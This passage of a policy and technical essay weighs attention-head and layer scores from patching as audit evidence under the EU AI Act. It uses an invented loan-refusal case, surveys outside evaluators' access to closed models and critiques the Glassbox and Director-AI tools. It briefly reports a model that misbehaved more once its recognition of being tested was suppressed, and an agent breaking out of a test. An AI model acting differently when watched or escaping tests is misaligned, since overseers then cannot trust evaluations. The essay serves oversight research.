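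Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas raised a different objection in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A person may understand a model's rule perfectly without knowing whether the rule is justified. They therefore recommended documenting the decisions people made while developing the model. In the loan case, such documentation might show why the supplier classed every salary gap as irregular and whether anyone had considered parental leave.

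A 2025 study by Fresz and others, cited by Dhaini and colleagues, examined explanation requirements in European and German law. It found that different laws call for different properties and that current techniques often fall short, particularly in how faithfully they describe the model and how well they indicate the uncertainty of an explanation. Component scores have both weaknesses, though a supplier can reduce them by testing several baselines and reporting how much the scores vary.

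The critics are right about the applicant, who needs a reason she can respond to. Their arguments are weaker against a regulator's use of internal evidence. A regulator may suspect that a supplier tuned its software to pass a known set of output tests, and examining the components could then suggest new tests. It would take experiments to show whether this catches discrimination that a larger set of output tests would miss, and the results will probably vary between systems.

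### Causes in a machine and people who answer for them

Even a perfect component score would leave open who should answer for the refusal. Suppose head 14 of layer 20 has the same score in each of these cases:

| What people did | Who has the most to explain |
|---|---|
| The supplier found the problem with parental leave in testing and sold the software without a warning | The supplier |
| The supplier warned the bank, which told officers to rely on the summaries anyway | The bank |
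| The bank gave officers the full file and time to check it, but one officer ignored the note about parental leave | The officer, and the bank for supervising the officer |

The score can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in what people knew, what they had a duty to do and what they could have done instead. A supplier that says "head 14 caused the error" has described part of a mechanism but still has to explain why it released a product containing that mechanism.

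Responsibility is harder to allocate when several organisations are involved. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the companies that supply a model, those that build an application on it, those that use the application and those that oversee it. The phrase "irregular income" could come from the model's training, an instruction to list anything unusual, or a bank rule that treats every gap alike. Patching might show that the same head was necessary in all three cases. To allocate responsibility, an investigator would also need contracts, instructions, test reports and the officer's account of the decision.

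Component evidence can affect that judgement indirectly, through what it suggests about the supplier's conduct. If the supplier's engineers had seen the head respond to parental leave before release, their test report would be evidence that the supplier knew about the risk. If a simple test would have revealed the risk, a regulator might ask why nobody ran one.

The applicant may also need more than an explanation. She might want the bank to correct the summary, reconsider the loan or pay for a loss. The bank can do these things, and a court or regulator may be able to order some of them. According to *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

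Annex IV requires the people responsible for test reports to date and sign them, which explicitly links technical evidence to a person. If the supplier relies on head scores to claim that an applicant's sex had no influence, an authority can ask the person who signed the report why they chose those files and what they did about the ones they left out.

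## Component scores in audits: access, tools, readers and records

Computing the component scores for a test report requires access to the inside of the model. Direct logit attribution requires the vectors that components add during a run. Patching also requires a way to replace them, and the fast estimates require gradients. A supplier that runs an open-weight model such as Llama-3.1-8B on its own computers has all of these, but one that sends loan files to a closed model through an API (an online interface) gets back only text and, from some developers, the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

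The supplier can use those probabilities to calculate the logit difference between "irregular" and "steady" if both are on the list. It can then fill in the salary gap, resend the file and see how far the difference falls, but it can't divide that fall among heads and FFN layers. Running the files through an open model would produce component scores for that model, not for the one the supplier used.

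### Who can look inside a closed model

The developer can compute component scores, and the European Commission may be able to. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or activations, so an expert who wanted to patch a model would have to argue that "technical means and tools" includes access to them. The power applies to the general-purpose model, not to the bank's summaries.

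Outside evaluators have usually had less access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reports that for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided API access to the final model and to a version without some safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. These would not let METR score an attention head. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's published post.

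In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, part of Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty for its work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had warned against this kind of tie in an open letter.

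METR's arrangement at Anthropic goes further. Since October, six METR employees have had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Press accounts differ on how the arrangement treats the model's architecture, a detail that matters a great deal for component scores. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, the architecture is off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, instead lists it among the details that Anthropic can remove from METR's publications.

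An evaluator who isn't allowed to see a model's architecture can't list its attention heads. If the evaluator can see the architecture and only has to accept redactions, they could compute the scores and publish a conclusion. A full table of scores by layer and head would show how many layers and heads the model has, so Anthropic would probably remove it in either case. METR can at least object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

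OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, quotes the terms and judges that they fall well short of employee-level access, because the projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Only the description of Goodfire's project explicitly mentions analysing model internals, and the main readers of that work will be OpenAI's own researchers.

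| Who | Access | Can they compute component scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer using an API | Text, sometimes token probabilities | No |
| Company running an open-weight model | Weights, activations and gradients | Yes |
| Developer | Everything | Yes |
| European Commission | API or other technical means, on request | Perhaps |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with limits on architecture | Unclear |
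| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Probably |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, with tools for independent tests | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of one large training run, with its records | Not from samples alone |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Unclear |

Access is of limited use to the public if the evaluator can't publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. One source added that information a lab regards as a trade secret can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. Component scores from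 a closed model would often be both relevant to its risk and regarded by the lab as a trade secret.

### What developers do with their own access

Developers have used internal evidence in safety assessments, though the best-known example used features from a sparse autoencoder rather than scores for heads or layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into simpler patterns. Anthropic used these features to examine whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested, and described the work in the model's system card, the safety report published with it in September 2025. When researchers suppressed representations linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations.

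This is a good precedent for using interventions in a safety report, but not for scoring heads and FFN layers, as a supplier would in Llama, because a feature can draw on many of these components and one head can contribute to many features. Incident investigators also have other evidence. METR's proposed method, as Tom's Guide describes it, is to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. For a company that wants to know why an agent broke out of a test, this seems a more sensible place to start than a ranking of heads.

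### Glassbox

Glassbox is an open-source toolkit that Ajay Pravin Mahale developed as a master's research project in Germany. It turns scores for attention heads into a draft of the technical documentation in Annex IV. The user types a prompt, a "correct" next word and an "incorrect" one. The software estimates each head's effect by attribution patching, selects a circuit, and calculates its sufficiency $S$ (how much of the logit difference the circuit accounts for) and comprehensiveness $C$ (how much of it disappears when the circuit is ablated). It combines them as

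$$F_1=\frac{2SC}{S+C}$$

and assigns a grade from A to D.

By default, the software estimates sufficiency by adding up the estimated scores of the heads in the circuit and dividing by the logit difference, which assumes that the heads don't interact. Mahale discloses this and provides a slower function that measures sufficiency by running the circuit. On the indirect object task, the estimate for GPT-2 small is 80%, while the measured value is about 100%. For GPT-2 medium, the estimate is 35% and the measured value is about 61%.

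The published results also conflict with one another. Each row below is for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, and the last column gives the value calculated by applying the formula to the published values.

| Where the figure appears | $S$ | $C$ | Published $F_1$ | Recalculated $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example for new users | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Reference values, 26-head circuit | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
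| Marketing page | Not given | Not given | 0.89, grade A | – |

The first mismatch is small, but it crosses the 0.50 boundary between grades C and D. Glassbox's marketing page, *The compliance layer for production AI*, shows the opening of the same sentence about Mary and John. If comprehensiveness is 0.37, $F_1$ can be at most 0.54, even with perfect sufficiency, so the 0.89 can't describe the circuit in the first row.

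The credit example has a deeper problem, which is that nothing in the prompt makes the expected answer correct. The prompt is "The loan applicant has a credit score of 620. The bank decision is", and the user has entered "approved" as the correct answer. The grade only measures how well a few heads account for the model's preference between two words, so a model that discriminated through a compact circuit could earn an A. GPT-2 small gets a B here with an $F_1$ of 0.61, although the published scale requires 0.65 for a B.

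Other parts of the report come from the user, who types in the provider's name and address, the system's purpose and the setting in which it will operate. For closed models such as GPT-4, the software rewords the prompt and varies its details to see how the answer changes. Mahale acknowledges that this method can't attribute an output to internal structure, but the results go into the same report template.

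Some of the optional checks are sensible, including four ways of corrupting the prompt, a test on held-out prompts, and a rule that blocks any analysis with fewer than 20 prompts. The example that produces an Annex IV report nevertheless uses one prompt. A log with linked checksums can reveal later tampering, but not whether the original entry was right.

Glassbox also includes a table of results for four models, among them Llama-2-7B, but the results come from a "dry run" on synthetic data that never loads a model. They are labeled as a dry run, though someone copying the table into a compliance file could easily miss the label.

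Mahale's legal notice describes the output as a draft that responsible people must review, complete and sign, and the grades as unofficial. The marketing page calls the same output "regulator-ready" and suggests submitting it directly to auditors. The performance figures are Mahale's own and appear not to have been independently validated. A supplier could use the toolkit to compute head scores for an open model, but it should leave the grades out of its documentation.

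### Director-AI

Director-AI, from the ANULUM Institute, checks model outputs for hallucinations. One of its modules adapts Sun and colleagues' ReDeEP method to name the FFN layers and heads behind a suspected error. ANULUM's *Mechanistic Interpretability (ReDeEP)* presents the result as a "regulator-facing explanation" for the EU AI Act and the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. For each layer, the module calculates

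$$\text{risk}=w_F\,k+w_A\,(1-a)$$

where $k$ is the size of the FFN layer's update and $a$ is the layer's attention to the supplied documents, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two weights are 0.5 by default. The module averages the risk over all layers and flags the response if the result is 0.5 or more.

The user has to extract $k$ and $a$ from the model and put them on that scale, and how they do this can change whether the module flags a response. Suppose every layer has $k=0.3$ and $a=0.2$. The risk is 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, so the module flags the response. If another user scales the same attention values to 0.4, the risk falls to 0.45 and the response passes. ANULUM doesn't describe how to calibrate the scale, the weights or the threshold.

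Sun and colleagues' results don't validate this formula, because neither of their scores measured the size of an update or the amount of attention, and they combined the scores in a regression instead of using preset weights. In Director-AI, the module lists the heads with the highest copying scores beside its verdict, but individual heads' scores don't affect the risk or the verdict.

The module's documentation describes no ablation or patching, so its report is correlational. The 75.6% balanced accuracy reported in ANULUM's *Director-AI* is for a separate model that checks claims against documents by comparing texts, so it isn't evidence that the module identifies the right layers. An engineer could use the module's report to choose which layers to test by patching, but a regulator shouldn't accept those layers as causes.

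### Whether non-experts can use patching results

Even a sound score has to make sense to the person reading the audit. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without programming skills patch a model with 70 billion parameters. The tool shows a grid of the words closest to each layer's internal state at each position. A user can drag a cell from the grid for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" onto the grid for "The Colosseum is in the city of", which may change the answer from Rome to Paris. Dragging a cell replaces the whole residual stream at one layer and position, so it is simpler than scoring a head or an FFN layer.

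The researchers randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use one of two tools for about an hour. Of these, 32 used PatchLens, where they followed a guided tutorial and could try their own prompts. The other 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of GPT-2.

| Result | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 13 knowledge questions | 7.44 | 8.66 |
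| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned difficulty with the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |

The knowledge result is inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. Many participants reused the form of the tutorial's questions with new content, so its examples may also explain some of the prompt writing.

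The more worrying result for audits is that PatchLens users rated their understanding above their measured accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine in the other group. Their weakest topics included the difference between a confident answer and a correct one. Lincroft and colleagues caution that these comparisons are descriptive, but they conclude that a tool should display what a single intervention can't establish next to the result, because readers may not connect the result with an earlier warning.

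In an earlier workshop, 13 philosophy students found interesting patterns but struggled to tell whether the patterns were general. Several said they trusted the method because they had talked to the organisers, which a loan officer reading an audit couldn't do. The main study showed that non-experts can run the experiment, but its questions covered how language models produce text, so it didn't test whether people could judge a claim based on patching.

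### An audit record for one word

No standard format exists for reporting component scores in a dispute. The record below uses invented numbers for the word "irregular" in the applicant's loan summary. The supplier runs an open-weight model, and its software always picks the most probable token.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a checksum of the weights, the software version and the numerical precision |
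| Disputed output | "irregular", after the words "The applicant has" |
| Original prompt | Her file, with no salary from March to July and a note about parental leave |
| Counterfactual prompt | The same file and note, with five normal salary payments filled in and the same number of tokens |
| Output measure | Logit of "irregular" minus logit of "steady" |
| Whole model | 2.4 on the original, −1.6 on the counterfactual |
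| Baseline | Each component's output on the other prompt, with the summary's earlier words held fixed |
| Components tested | All 1,024 heads and 32 FFN layers, in both directions |
| Head 14 of layer 20, restoration | −1.6 rises to −0.4, a gain of 1.2 |
| Head 14 of layer 20, removal | 2.4 falls to 2.0, a loss of 0.4 |
| Five heads, including this one, removed together | 2.4 falls to −0.3, a loss of 2.7, and the model writes "steady" |
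| Control | 100 random groups of five heads, with an average loss of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.6 |
| Second baseline | Average outputs over files with full salaries, giving the five heads a loss of 1.9 |
| Other files | 40 matched pairs, with an average loss of 2.3 (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6) and a changed word in 34 |

The investigator chose the five heads using a separate set of files before testing this one. Otherwise, the search could have picked heads that happened to work on her file, and the comparison with random groups would have been unfair.

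A report that gave only the value of 1.2 for head 14 of layer 20 would mislead readers, because "irregular" stays well ahead when that head is removed. Removing the group changes the word only with the first baseline. With average outputs, "irregular" still leads by a logit difference of 0.5, so a report of this result has to state which replacement was used.

The 40 other files show how far the result carries over to similar applicants. To check the error in this one result, the investigator can repeat the run. The parental leave note appears in both prompts, so the record is not evidence of how the model handles it.

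The record supports the claim that, with the earlier text unchanged, giving these five heads the outputs they produce for the same file with full salary payments makes this version of the model write "steady" instead of "irregular". It also supports the weaker claim that the same replacement usually changes the word on files like those tested. It doesn't support the claim that head 14 of layer 20 caused the error, or that the model can produce the word only through these five heads. A supplier using a closed model could complete the first six rows if the API returned both words' probabilities, but would have to identify the model by its version name because it couldn't compute a checksum of the weights.
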